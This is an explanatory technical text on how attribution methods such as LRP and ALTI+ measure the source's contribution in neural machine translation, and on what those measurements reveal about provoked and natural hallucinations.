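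$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \|\tilde{y}_t\|_1 - d_j)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \|\tilde{y}_t\|_1 - d_k)}$$

In an invented example with two coordinates and no bias, the vectors are (3, 1) for a source word, (0.2, −0.2) for the source's EOS token and (0.8, 1.2) for the residual. They sum to the output, (4, 2), whose L1 norm is 6. Their L1 distances from the output are 2, 6 and 4, and subtracting these from 6 gives scores of 4, 0 and 2. Dividing by the total score gives the word a share of 0.67, EOS 0 and the residual 0.33. The attention weight on EOS affects this result only through the length of the EOS vector.

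Like LRP with β set to 0, ALTI+ discards anything that works against the output, since a vector pointing away from the output scores 0. Oddly, a vector that points in the same direction as the output but is twice as long also scores 0, because it is exactly as far from the output as a vector of zeros. This second case matters only when large vectors partly cancel each other out.

### Multiplying shares through the layers

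A decoder layer has two attention blocks, and ALTI+ combines them before moving on to the next layer. Suppose cross-attention gets 0.3 of its output from the source and 0.7 from the residual. The residual comes from self-attention over the prefix, and ALTI+ has already divided that block's output in the same way, say 0.6 for "The" and 0.4 for the start marker. Multiplying these two shares by 0.7 gives the layer's totals, which are 0.3 for the source, 0.42 for "The" and 0.28 for the start marker.

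ALTI+ then follows every path through the network, multiplies the shares along each path, and adds up the paths that end at the same token. With a single prefix position and source shares $s_l$ in each layer, the source contribution after layer $l$ is

$$r_l = (1 - s_l)\, r_{l-1} + s_l, \qquad r_1 = s_1$$

If the source share is 0.6 in the lower of two layers and 0.3 in the upper, the upper layer gets 0.3 directly from the source and 0.7 from the vector below, 60% of which came from the source. The source contribution is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.72. If the source share is only 0.05 in both layers, the contribution is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.0975.

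A decoder that draws 0.6 from the source in the lower layer and nothing in the upper one still has a source contribution of 0.6. Small shares also accumulate, so a six-layer decoder that draws 0.05 from the source in each layer has a source contribution of about 0.26. To keep the contribution below 0.10, the average share must be under about 0.017 per layer.

When the prefix has several positions, the vectors at earlier positions also contain source information. Suppose the lower layer's source share is 0.5 at the earlier of two positions and 0.2 at the latest. In the upper layer, the latest position draws 0.3 from the source, 0.2 from the earlier position and 0.5 from its own vector below. The source's total contribution to the latest position is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Full ALTI+ does this calculation with matrices that have a row for every position.

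A further multiplication takes the shares from the encoder's output vectors back to the source tokens. The shares in the encoder add up to 1 for every vector, so this step divides the source contribution among the source tokens without changing its total, as in LRP.

ALTI+ also multiplies non-negative shares, so it could lose detail with depth. But it still attributes 41% of an encoder vector to the token at the same position in the six-layer German–English model, and 47% in a multilingual model with twelve encoder layers. If the shares had converged, each token would contribute about the same share to every vector, so the loss can't have been severe in these encoders.

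Ferrando and colleagues leave two parts of the network out of ALTI+, one of which is the feed-forward network in each decoder layer. This network can strengthen or suppress what a vector contains. If it removed most of the source information that cross-attention had just added, the ALTI+ scores would not reflect the change.

ALTI+ also leaves out the final softmax. It explains the last layer's output vector rather than the choice of a word, so its shares are the same for "friendly" as for any other candidate at that position. LRP leaves out the softmax too, but it includes the feed-forward networks, and it explains one particular word because it starts from that word's logit. At the first step, ALTI+ counts the start marker as a prefix token, so its source contribution there is not fixed at 1, as it is in LRP.

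### What the scores look like in ordinary translation

Source contribution varies within a translation, even a good one. Voita and colleagues measured it for English–French systems on 1,000 sentence pairs, each with 20 source and 23 target tokens so that they could average the results at each position. The source contribution fell as the translation grew, and dropped sharply when the model predicted the EOS token. They suggest that a longer prefix leaves less uncertainty about which source tokens to use, but that more work is needed to keep the sentence fluent. Sentences of other lengths showed the same pattern.

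They also calculated the entropy of the source contributions, which measures how widely the source's contribution is spread across its tokens. Entropy rose until about two thirds of the way through the translation and then fell, but was very high for the final punctuation mark and EOS. Ending a sentence apparently requires information from across the source.

Voita's team trained systems on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs, and those with more data generally had a higher source contribution and lower entropy. During training, the source contribution first fell, then rose, then fell slightly. Source contribution was also higher when the prefix came from the model's own translation than when it came from a human one, possibly because the model's translations are simpler.

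Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to the multilingual model M2M-100. The source contribution was much lower for translations from English into Zulu and Xhosa than for translations from English into French and Spanish. They found no such gap when the model translated into English. They suspect that the model treats a prefix in a language it has seen little of as if it were a disturbed one, but say this needs more research.

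The model also receives language tags, special tokens that specify the language. In one Spanish–English example, the tags contributed almost the same amount to nearly every output token, and less only to proper names and borrowed English words. A tag on the source side adds to the source contribution but carries no information about the sentence's meaning.

A source contribution of 0.4, for example, could be normal in a Zulu translation or near the end of a sentence, but worryingly low for the third word of a French translation. A fixed threshold makes sense only for a particular model and language pair, and preferably a particular length.

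### The disagreement over EOS

The two methods seem to give contradictory results for the source's EOS token. It has more influence than any other source token under LRP, but contributes almost nothing through cross-attention under ALTI+. To compare source positions with LRP, Voita and colleagues divided each token's relevance at every step by the source's total, summed the results over the whole translation and rescaled them so that the average source token scored 1. The final punctuation mark and the last word before it also scored above the rest.

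The ALTI+ finding concerns the encoder's output vector at the EOS position and its effect within single decoder layers, while the LRP finding concerns EOS as an input token, traced through the whole network. Since more than half of an encoder vector comes from other tokens, information from EOS can also reach the decoder through the vectors of other words. If EOS supplied 5% of every word's vector, the full ALTI+ calculation would give it about 5% of the source's share, even if the decoder took nothing from the EOS position. But 5% is average for a token in a 20-token source sentence, so EOS would have to supply much more than that to match the LRP result.

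ALTI+ also differs from LRP in treating the attention weights as fixed numbers and giving credit only for the vectors they multiply. LRP passes relevance through the softmax, so it can also give credit for where the attention goes. The models differ too, with one translating English into French and the other German into English. Finding the cause would require applying both methods to the same model, which neither paper does.

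The disagreement matters for hallucinations because both methods count EOS as part of the source. Suppose a decoder puts nearly all its attention on EOS in every layer and draws little from any other token. ALTI+ would give a source contribution close to zero. LRP could give a substantial one if it assigns a lot of relevance to EOS here too, although the decoder uses almost none of the sentence's meaning. That might be one reason why source contribution dropped during hallucinations when measured with ALTI+, but not when Xu and colleagues measured it with LRP. Reporting the share of EOS and punctuation separately from the share of the words would help check this.

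### What a share leaves open

A source contribution can differ from the source's effect on the prediction. Suppose the prefix gives one word a logit of 5.0 and another 4.9, and the source adds 0.3 to the second, for a total of 5.2. The source accounts for only 6% of the winning logit, but without it the first word would have won. A large contribution can also have little effect. If half of the prediction of "friendly" comes from *freundlich* when the prefix alone would have been enough, the source contribution is 0.5 but the log-ratio is close to zero.

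A cross-attention vector that is nearly the same for every source would also count toward the source contribution, which could be well above zero even though replacing the German sentence would change nothing.

A high share doesn't mean the translation is right, either. A model that translates *Stockholm* as "Oslo" is probably drawing heavily on the source.

Both methods take the prefix as given. If the source leads a model to choose "staff", that influence counts as source contribution at that step. At later steps, "staff" is part of the prefix, so its influence counts as prefix contribution even though the source led the model to choose it. If the source determined the first words of a hallucination, the measured source contribution could therefore still be low for the rest of it.

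### Checks on the methods

*Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes plausibility, how well an explanation matches human intuition, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects what the model did. The main check on ALTI+ concerns plausibility. Ferrando and colleagues compared it with human word alignments and found an error rate of 38.8%, against 47.7% for raw attention weights. Both figures are averages over five models trained with different random seeds, and varied by only 1.3 and 1.7 points between models. A variant that used vector lengths and also took account of layer normalisation and the residual connection reached 42.5%.

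This check covers only the cross-attention of the fifth decoder layer. It tests which source tokens get the most credit. It does not test how the total divides between source and prefix, or the multiplication through the layers, so a method could rank the source tokens perfectly and still get the source contribution wrong.

Some independent evidence supports the encoder half of ALTI+. By its measure, the share of each vector that comes from its own token falls from layer to layer, closely matching an earlier analysis of how much information the vectors retain about their tokens. Brunner and colleagues (2020), using a different model and method, estimated this share at only about 10% after the last layer, yet they could identify the original token from its vector 93% of the time. If both figures are right, a small share can be enough to identify a word.

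LRP has been tested less in translation. Voita and colleagues don't compare its shares with any outside standard. Their evidence is that the results mostly go in the expected direction. For example, training that reduces exposure bias raises the source contribution.

One could test faithfulness directly by removing the tokens with the highest shares and checking whether the model's probability for its chosen word falls. Researchers have done this with other attribution methods in translation, but neither Voita's nor Ferrando's paper does. To test the source contribution, one could replace the source with an unrelated sentence and check whether tokens with high source contributions lose the most probability.

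### Attribution tests from 2026

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on the principle that a good explanation of one model should help to train another. For each sentence pair, they computed a map of how much each source token contributed to each target token in a trained translation model, the teacher. They then trained a new model, the student, on 220,000 sentence pairs and built the teacher's maps into its encoder attention. The table gives some of the German–English BLEU scores they got with two teachers by multiplying the student's attention scores by the map.

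| Map | Marian-MT as teacher | mBART as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 26.1 |
| Attention weights | 45.8 | 39.0 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 51.4 |
| Gradient × activation, last encoder layer | 37.7 | 32.2 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 24.9 |

Value zeroing replaces one token's value vector with zeros and measures how much the output vector changes. The methods in the last two rows use gradients. Random maps lowered the score to 23.0 and roughly diagonal ones to 21.6, so the gains depend on what the maps contain. Having the student reproduce the teacher's translations instead of human ones is closer to a test of faithfulness, and it changed the ranking little.

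With mBART, attention weights did much worse than value zeroing. The last source token got the most weight for every target token, which resembles the attention on EOS that ALTI+ discounts. Adding this attention map to the student's attention or averaging the two, instead of multiplying them, made the student perform worse than it did with no map.

The very large gains are suspicious, though, because the researchers computed each map with the full target sentence available and also gave it to the student at test time. A map can therefore help by revealing part of the answer, even if it doesn't describe the teacher's reasoning. Nourbakhsh's team also found that the most useful maps were the ones another Transformer could most easily learn to reproduce. For the Marian-MT maps, the BLEU score correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with how well that Transformer recovered the three highest-scoring source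 tokens. The test may thus favour maps that look like attention.

They tested neither ALTI+ nor LRP and left out the prefix. They rescaled the scores for each target token to run from 0 to 1, which removes any difference between a token that depended heavily on the source and one that barely did. Their results show that attribution methods can give very different results for the same model, but they don't show whether any method measures the source contribution correctly.

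Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied four large language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*. They used sentences where the right word, such as a pronoun, often depends on an earlier sentence. They forced individual attention heads to give a chosen amount of attention to the relevant word and measured how often the model still preferred the correct translation.

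Some heads that normally attended strongly to the relevant word turned out not to matter. For two of them in EuroLLM 1.7B, setting that attention anywhere from 1% to 99% made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. Maka and colleagues suspect that other heads do the same job. So a part of the network can take in a lot from a token without being necessary for the prediction, and a high share in ALTI+ or LRP could also be misleading for this reason.

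Maka's team also found that gradients were unreliable for single examples. As they raised a head's attention, the gradient for an individual sentence could change sign, while the average over many sentences changed steadily in one direction. LRP might have the same weakness because its Taylor step uses a gradient at a single point, but they did not test it. Voita and colleagues report only averages over 1,000 sentence pairs, which would smooth out such errors, but detecting a hallucination requires a reliable score for one sentence.

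## Source contribution in provoked hallucinations

Natural hallucinations are rare, so the first researchers to measure source contribution during hallucinations provoked the ones they studied. Source contribution fell when Voita and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues changed the target prefix, but rose slightly when Xu and colleagues changed the decoder's other input, the source. Dale and colleagues later called the hallucinations in the two prefix experiments "highly artificial". How much we can learn from any of these results about ordinary translation depends on why they disagree.

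### A prefix from the wrong sentence

Voita and colleagues tested an English–French Transformer, trained on 1 million sentence pairs, on their usual evaluation set of 1,000 pairs of equal length. For each English sentence, they gave the decoder one of three French prefixes: the opening of the human translation, the opening of the model's own translation, or a random prefix, taken from the human translation of a different English sentence by shuffling the French side of the evaluation set. They then used LRP, which passes a prediction's score back through the network, to divide the score of the model's top-ranked next token between the English sentence and the French prefix.

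In an invented German–English example, the source is *Das Zimmer ist sauber.* ("The room is clean."). At the third step, the prefix from the human translation would be "The room", and a random prefix might be "The committee". The model predicts the next token in both cases, and LRP measures how much the German sentence contributes to that prediction.

At the second step, when the random prefix was a single token, source contribution was already far lower than with the human translation, and it stayed far lower at every later position. (The paper shows the size of the drop only in a plot.) The entropy of the source contributions was high and roughly constant across positions, so the little that the source contributed was spread over many English tokens instead of coming mainly from the few that mattered for the next French word.

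Voita and colleagues conclude that the model tends to fall into a hallucination mode even when the random prefix is very short. They contrast this with earlier work in which a language model recovered from an artificially distorted history. But the experiment measures only one next-token prediction at a time, after text that the researchers chose, so the model never writes a whole translation that a reader could judge to be detached. The conclusion therefore relies on treating low source contribution as a sign of hallucination, and that link needs testing. Xu and colleagues call such cases "pseudo-hallucinations".

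### Training that changes the balance

Exposure bias may explain the drop, because a decoder that has only seen correct prefixes learns to rely on them. If so, training that makes the prefix less reliable should raise source contribution. Voita and colleagues tested this with minimum risk training, which scores whole translations sampled from the model. They also tested word dropout, replacing 10% of tokens with random ones in the source for one model and in the target for another. The table compares each model with one trained normally.

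| Training | Source contribution, model-written prefix | Source contribution, random prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum risk training | Higher | Highest of all the models |
| Word dropout on the target | Higher | Higher |
| Word dropout on the source | No noticeable change | Lower |

With random prefixes, word dropout on the source or target side lowered that side's contribution. This suggests that how much a decoder relies on each input depends partly on how reliable that input was in training. When the prefix was the model's own, minimum risk training was also the only method that made source contributions more focused (lower entropy), while both kinds of word dropout spread them over more tokens.

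Voita and colleagues explain the results for minimum risk training by saying that it completely removes exposure bias, so random prefixes disrupt the model less. That claim may be too strong, because the candidates in this training are the model's own translations of the source sentence, and the translation of an unrelated sentence would seldom be among them. Either what the model learns from milder mistakes also helps with much worse ones, or the sentence-level score accounts for the improvement.

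More training data also raises source contribution, whether a human or a model wrote the prefix, but Voita and colleagues don't report results with random prefixes for their larger models. Their random-prefix result comes from a model trained on little data, which already relied less on the source, so the drop might be smaller in a model trained on 30 million sentence pairs.

Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, raised source contribution by adding unnatural target sentences to the training data. They started with 133,000 to 188,000 sentence pairs from TED talks for each of three language pairs, English with German, Hebrew and Vietnamese. They then added altered copies in which, for example, the target sentence was reversed or random dictionary entries replaced matching words on both sides. In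 a reversed sentence, the previous words are a poor guide to the next one, so the decoder has to rely more on the encoder. A special token in the source marked which kind of output the model should produce.

In all six translation directions, the ordinarily trained model had the lowest source contribution under LRP, and the models trained with several kinds of altered copies had the highest. The best combination also improved translation of unfamiliar text, raising BLEU on English–German software text from 3.0 to 13.2. The models trained with several kinds of altered copies produced fewer apparent hallucinations on unfamiliar text than the ordinary model.

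Two details weaken the link with detachment. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues counted a translation as a probable hallucination if its adjusted BLEU score was below 10 and the rival system's was at least 20 points higher. In one of their examples, the software phrase "To Select an Object" became German for "To select an object in order to select an object", which is repetitive rather than detached. The models with altered copies also had the extra task token in the source, which the ordinary model lacked, and LRP counts that token's share as source contribution. Some of the increase could therefore come from a token that carries no information about the sentence. A separate figure for that token would settle the matter.

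### An unknown token in the prefix

To provoke hallucinations, Ferrando and colleagues added an unknown token, a placeholder for text that the vocabulary can't represent, to the target prefix. They used their six-layer German–English model, which was trained on proceedings of the European Parliament, and compared its translations with and without the token. They counted the translation with the token as a hallucination if it scored no more than 3 BLEU and the translation without it scored at least 20.

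Ferrando and colleagues measured a much lower source contribution when they perturbed the prefix, using ALTI+, which multiplies each token's share through the layers. They conclude that the model "largely ignores source tokens during hallucinations". Again, the paper reports the drop only in plots. This test is closer to a real hallucination than one with a random French prefix, because the model generates the words after the perturbation itself and a rule checks that the translation has gone wrong. The rule doesn't distinguish fully detached outputs from repetitive or truncated ones.

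The unknown token is an unusual disturbance, though, because byte-pair encoding can split almost any word into known pieces. The model had probably seen the token rarely, if at all, in training, so it is unclear what the decoder should do with it. Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues replaced some target words with the same kind of token in training, so that the prefix would be less informative and the model would rely more on the source. Whether an unknown token makes a decoder rely more or less on the source may therefore depend on whether the model was trained with such tokens.

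Any share of the contribution that ALTI+ assigns to the unknown token reduces the share left for the source and the model's own words. If the token received a large share at every step because of its unusual vector, source contribution would fall even if the model used its own words no more than usual. Comparing the unknown token's contribution with that of the rest of the prefix could test this.

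### Good reasons to follow a bad prefix

Both experiments face a more general objection. After "The committee", no next word can both continue the English and translate *Das Zimmer ist sauber.* The decoder can either produce good English about a committee or abandon the sentence, a choice the model never had to make in training. Continuing the sentence is reasonable, and a correct attribution method should then attribute most of the prediction to the prefix. The drop in source contribution might simply result from the prefix the researchers supplied.

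*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) makes a related argument about large language models. In its example, a model has produced "Le chien est" ("The dog is") and predicts "noir" ("black"). A method that divides the credit between the prompt and the prefix gives much of it to "Le chien est", which can be correct because those words help predict the next one. The paper calls it the "self-attribution fallacy" to treat that attribution as an answer to a question about the prompt. Similarly, when the researchers supplied the first unrelated words of a hallucination themselves, low source contribution afterwards can't explain why the content departs from the source.

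This objection is weaker for very short prefixes. The first token of a French sentence is often an article or pronoun, such as "Le" or "Il", which could begin a translation of many English sentences. Given only "Le" and an English sentence about a clean room, the model could still take the next noun from the English, even if the article has the wrong gender. A large average drop after one such token is hard to explain as sensible use of the prefix. It would be easier to explain if the drop came mostly from sentences with a more specific first token, such as a name or a year. Voita and colleagues could have separated these cases by checking whether each random token could plausibly start a translation of the source.

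Even if the objection is right, the experiments still help explain one stage of a hallucination. In ordinary use, a model can choose a bad first word on its own, and its prefix then also disagrees with the source. The random-prefix results suggest that a decoder in that position will often keep following its own words, but they don't explain why it chose the bad word.

### Damage to the source

Xu and colleagues trained an English–Chinese Transformer on 18 million sentence pairs and drew 50,000 of those pairs at random. They altered the English in one of three ways and let the model translate it without a forced prefix, using a beam size of 4.

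- For misspellings, they deleted characters with a probability of 0.1.
- For title-casing, they capitalised the first letter of words with a probability of 0.1.
- For insertions, they put one random token at the start of the sentence. It could be a common token, a rare one, one of middling frequency or a punctuation mark.

They identified hallucinations with a BLEU rule similar to that of Ferrando and colleagues, using cut-offs of 30 and 3, and discarded outputs that copied the damaged source. This left 623 pairs of good and hallucinated translations for misspelling, 270 for title-casing and 1,307 for insertion, or 2,200 in all.

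In one example, the source says that Republicans Abroad are not running a similar election and won't have delegates at the convention. The model translated this correctly. Then five of the 25 words lost a letter, so that the sentence began "Repulicans Abroad ar not runing a simila election". Most readers would still understand it, but the model produced a Chinese sentence about administrators' right to keep or remove comments, which looks like part of a website's terms of use.

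Average source contribution, measured with LRP, was about 0.1 higher for the hallucinations than for the good translations. It should have been lower if the decoder had switched to language-model mode. Xu and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis of low source contribution "does not hold on actual hallucinations generated by the model itself". They suggest that earlier results differed because a forced random prefix doesn't resemble what a model writes by itself.

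They also examined the source's EOS token, to which LRP can give a lot of credit. It supplied 10.8% of the source's contribution in the hallucinations and 11.2% in the good translations. Both figures are about three times the average per token for a 30-token source, so LRP did give EOS extra credit, but about equally in both groups. This therefore doesn't explain the missing drop. The paper doesn't give the corresponding figures for punctuation.

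To make the two groups comparable, Xu and colleagues used only 30-token sources and cut every output off after 15 tokens. The result covers only the opening of each translation, where source contribution is normally highest. A hallucination that drew on the source at first and then continued from the English or Chinese already generated could look normal in this comparison. The medical system that produced "Do not drive or use machines" seemed to fail this way, although within a few words.

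All the sentences also came from the training data. Raunak and colleagues found that a model is much more likely to hallucinate on altered versions of sentences it has memorised. If that happened here, a few words of the damaged English might have triggered a memorised Chinese sentence, and the source would have contributed heavily to an output unrelated to it.

### Few source tokens, and the same ones at each step

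The total was almost unchanged, but the pattern of contributions inside the source was very different. Xu and colleagues measured two aspects of it. One is the share of source tokens that contribute a fair amount over the whole output. With $R_t(x_i)$ as before for the contribution of source token $x_i$ at step $t$, and with $n$ source tokens and $T$ output tokens, the normalised contribution of a source token is

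$$\bar{R}(x_i) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{n\,R_t(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_t(x_j)}$$

so the average source token has a value of 1. The High-Contribution Ratio is the fraction of source tokens whose value exceeds a threshold $\lambda_0$:

$$r(\lambda_0) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\bar{R}(x_i) > \lambda_0\big]$$

A low ratio means that a few source tokens supply most of what the source contributes.

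The other measure, Source Contribution Staticity, is high when the contributions come from the same source tokens as the output grows. The output is a series of segments of $k$ tokens each. For every segment, the researchers averaged the contribution vectors, which list the contribution of each source token. If $\mathbf{v}_m$ is the average vector of segment $m$ and there are $M$ segments, the score is the mean cosine similarity between neighbours:

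$$s_k = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M-1}\frac{\mathbf{v}_m\cdot\mathbf{v}_{m+1}}{\|\mathbf{v}_m\|\,\|\mathbf{v}_{m+1}\|}$$

The score is 1 if the distribution never changes and 0 if neighbouring segments draw on entirely different tokens. For each output, Xu and colleagues took the highest score across segment lengths of one, two and three tokens. Longer segments help capture repetition, because an output that draws alternately on two source tokens scores 0 with one-token segments but 1 with two-token segments.

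Suppose a source and an output have four tokens each. In an idealised good translation, each output token draws on a different source token. In a hypothetical hallucination, every output token takes 40% of its source contribution from each of the first two source tokens and 10% from each of the other two.

| | Good translation | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised contributions | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6, 1.6, 0.4, 0.4 |
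| High-Contribution Ratio, threshold 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 |
| High-Contribution Ratio, threshold 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Staticity | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy at each step (nats) | 0 | 1.19 |

The ratio depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.9 it is lower for the hallucination, as the researchers expected, but at 1.2 it is higher. They chose the threshold that gave the largest difference, separately for LRP and attention, which makes the effects look larger than they would with a threshold fixed in advance.

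The table below gives each effect as a standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the hallucinations scored higher. The researchers classed a hallucination as repetitive if it had at least three more repeated word sequences than the source. The others were relatively fluent. All the differences are statistically significant.

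| Measure | Method | Repetitive hallucinations | Fluent hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Contribution Ratio | LRP | −1.05 | −1.13 |
| High-Contribution Ratio | Attention | −1.03 | +0.51 |
| Staticity | LRP | +3.16 | +2.16 |
| Staticity | Attention | +1.92 | −1.10 |

Under LRP, both kinds of hallucination drew on fewer source tokens and relied on the same ones throughout. The effects on staticity are very large. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen fluent hallucination would be more static than a randomly chosen good translation about 94% of the time, and more concentrated about 79% of the time.

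The two measures aren't independent. In the example, the good translation has an even average only because each output token draws on a different source token. If they all drew on the same one, the average would be concentrated too. The finding that few source tokens matter may therefore follow partly from the finding that the pattern hardly changes.

The source tokens that contributed most tended to be near the beginning of the sentence. This held for misspelling and title-casing, which can affect any part of the sentence, so the inserted token isn't the only explanation. In good translations, tokens near the end contributed more, which Xu and colleagues suggest could help the model decide when to stop.

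Neither measure depends much on how large the source's total share is. A decoder that took 90% of each prediction from the same two source tokens would have about the same scores as one that took 5% from them. A static pattern is therefore compatible with both heavy and light use of the source. It suggests that the source isn't guiding the translation word by word, as it does when a decoder moves from *Zimmer* to *sauber*. That isn't certain, though, because an encoder vector contains information about the whole sentence, and the decoder might take different information from the same token at different steps.

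### Why attention and LRP have opposite signs

For fluent hallucinations, attention gives the opposite result to LRP on both measures. Attention was spread over more source tokens and changed more from step to step than in good translations. This also differs from the natural hallucinations that Onyshchuk and colleagues studied, in which attention moved unusually little.

A model's attention may look static even when it translates well because most of the weight goes to uninformative tokens at every step. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) found that 83% to 91% of the cross-attention in a 600-million-parameter translation model from Meta went to tokens without content, mostly EOS, with some on language tags and punctuation.

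Suppose a good translation gives EOS an attention weight of 0.85 at two neighbouring steps and the remaining 0.15 to a different word each time. The cosine similarity is 0.97, although the decoder has moved from one word to another. Suppose a hallucination gives EOS 0.9 and one word 0.1 at the first step, then EOS 0.3 and the same word 0.7 at the next. The similarity is 0.49, although the word hasn't changed. A method that gives EOS little credit would rate the good translation as changing and the hallucination as static, which is the pattern LRP found.

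This is only a possible explanation, because Xu and colleagues used a different model. Mutisya and Mugane remove the tokens without content and rescale the remaining weights. Repeating the comparison on the 2,200 pairs with this correction would show whether the signs for attention reverse.

### Three explanations for the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once. The table also includes the natural hallucinations that Dale and colleagues measured, because they narrow the possible explanations for the other results.

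| Study | What the researchers changed | Method | How they identified a hallucination | Source contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | Whole prefix | LRP | Not checked | Lower |
| Ferrando and colleagues | One prefix token | ALTI+ | BLEU rule | Lower |
| Xu and colleagues | Source | LRP | BLEU rule | About 0.1 higher |
| Dale and colleagues | Nothing | ALTI+ | Translators | Lower |

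The forced prefix best explains the difference between the two LRP studies. Both used the same LRP rule, so the attribution method can't be the cause. The French model had 1 million training pairs and the Chinese model had 18 million. More data raises source contribution, but that alone would hardly turn a large drop into a small rise. However, a forced prefix can't explain why source contribution was low in natural hallucinations, which had no forced prefix.

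The difference in attribution method could explain the contrast between the results for the Chinese hallucinations and those of the two studies that used ALTI+. LRP passes credit through the attention softmax and the feed-forward networks, and ALTI+ does neither. If the decoder used the source mainly to determine where to attend, LRP could assign the source more credit than ALTI+ would. But LRP did show a drop in source contribution in the random-prefix experiment, so it can detect one.

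Many of the Chinese outputs may also not have been fully detached, since the BLEU rule doesn't check for that. Xu and colleagues separated repetitive outputs from fluent ones for the pattern measures, but they plotted total source contribution for all the hallucinations together. To use invented numbers, if half of them were repetitive with a source contribution 0.3 above normal, and half were fluent with one 0.1 below normal, the average would be 0.1 above normal. The plot would then hide the drop that the hypothesis predicts. However, the loose BLEU rule doesn't explain why Ferrando and colleagues found a drop, because theirs was just as loose.

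Damaging the source may cause a different kind of failure. Misspelled words break into unusual pieces, and Yan and colleagues found that poor source embeddings explained much of the difficulty of the sentences their model translated worst. A decoder could rely on such a source as much as usual and still produce nonsense because the source vectors are misleading. Source contribution would stay normal, and the translation would be detached from the source only in content. This would explain the Chinese result without any fault in LRP, but it would also make that result a poor guide to hallucinations on clean text.

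Source contributions were widely spread after a random prefix but concentrated in the Chinese hallucinations. These findings can both be right, because entropy is measured at a single step, while the High-Contribution Ratio is averaged over the whole output. In the four-token example, the hallucination has higher entropy at each step than the good translation, yet fewer source tokens exceed a threshold of 0.9. Nobody has calculated both measures on the same outputs.

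### An experiment that would separate them

The easiest test would be to run ALTI+ on the 2,200 pairs, since Xu and colleagues released their code and data. The analysis should report repetitive and fluent outputs separately. If ALTI+ shows a clear drop in source contribution where LRP shows a rise, the choice of attribution method affects the result. If the two methods agree, researchers can instead examine the prefix, the damage to the source and the label.

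A fuller experiment would use one model throughout. The German–English model of Guerreiro and colleagues is a good choice because professional translators have already labelled natural hallucinations from it. Researchers would provoke more hallucinations with random prefixes, unknown tokens and damaged sources, then measure the source contribution to every output with both LRP and ALTI+, reporting EOS and punctuation separately from the words. Translators who didn't know how each output was produced would decide whether it was fully detached.

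If forced prefixes cause the drop in source contribution, both attribution methods should show it only when the researchers chose the prefix. If the "fully detached" label matters, both should show a drop in the outputs that translators give that label, whatever provoked them, and little or none in the others. Replacing the source with an unrelated sentence and recalculating each token's probability would check this without relying on either method.

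Another comparison would separate the effect of the prefix from that of the damaged source. Researchers could take a hallucination that the model wrote freely from a damaged sentence and force it as the prefix when translating the undamaged sentence, so that only the source differs. If source contribution stayed the same and the next tokens still ignored the sentence, the prefix would be enough to sustain the hallucination. If the model returned to translating, the damaged source must have been sustaining it.

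## Source contribution in natural hallucinations

Forcing prefixes lowered source contribution but damaging sources did not, so results on provoked hallucinations depend on how researchers provoke them. Dale and colleagues were the first to test natural hallucinations. They applied ALTI+ to the 3,415 labelled German–English translations, using the Transformer that had produced them, and averaged the source contribution over each translation's output tokens. If a hallucinating decoder makes little use of the source, fully detached outputs should have the lowest averages.

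They almost always did. The AUROC for fully detached hallucinations was 98.7, against 93.5 for log-probability.

AUROC barely reflects false alarms when hallucinations are rare, so Dale's team also measured precision at 90% recall. This is the share of flagged translations that are hallucinations, with the threshold set to catch 90% of all hallucinations. The table compares ALTI+ and log-probability with two outside models, LaBSE and XNLI. XNLI estimates whether the source and the translation each follow from the other.

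| Detector | Fully detached: AUROC | Fully detached: precision | All hallucinations: AUROC | All hallucinations: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI+ | 98.7 | 67.4% | 84.9 | 12.5% |
| Log-probability | 93.5 | 31.0% | 83.0 | 13.9% |
| LaBSE | 98.5 | 70.3% | 91.7 | 25.9% |
| XNLI | 98.7 | 60.4% | 90.9 | 24.1% |

On fully detached outputs, ALTI+ has more than twice the precision of log-probability and does about as well as the outside models. Its advantage over log-probability disappears when strongly detached and repetitive outputs count as hallucinations too. To catch 90% of the 323 hallucinations, ALTI+ has to flag about 2,300 translations, two thirds of the dataset. Its precision is then 12.5%, slightly better than the 9.5% from flagging translations at random.

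The result for full detachment is the best evidence so far that natural hallucinations are associated with low source contribution, but it comes from one model and only 44 different English texts. If copies of the same text have similar scores, there are fewer independent cases than outputs.

### What the precision means in ordinary use

Hallucinations are far more common in the dataset than in ordinary translations, so precision measured on it doesn't apply to them. Guerreiro and colleagues counted 118 fully detached outputs. Dale and colleagues give no count, but they mention drawing 150 fully detached sentences from the dataset for another experiment, which would require repeats if there were only 118. The calculation below uses 118 and applies the same error rates to a million ordinary translations, assuming that one in 10,000 is fully detached.

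| | Labelled dataset | A million ordinary translations |
|---|---|---|
| Fully detached | 118 | 100 |
| Caught by ALTI+ | 106 | 90 |
| Other translations | 3,297 | 999,900 |
| False alarms (1.6% of the others) | 51 | About 15,600 |
| Precision | 67% | 0.6% |

An editor who checked every flagged translation would find about one hallucination in every 170. The uncertainty about the number of fully detached cases matters little, since with 150 cases instead of 118, the false-alarm rate would be 2.0% and the precision just under 0.5%.

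The estimate is too pessimistic. The other 3,297 translations are in the dataset because at least one of ten methods had flagged them as suspicious, and about a third of them contain errors. A typical correct translation should be easier to tell apart from a hallucination.

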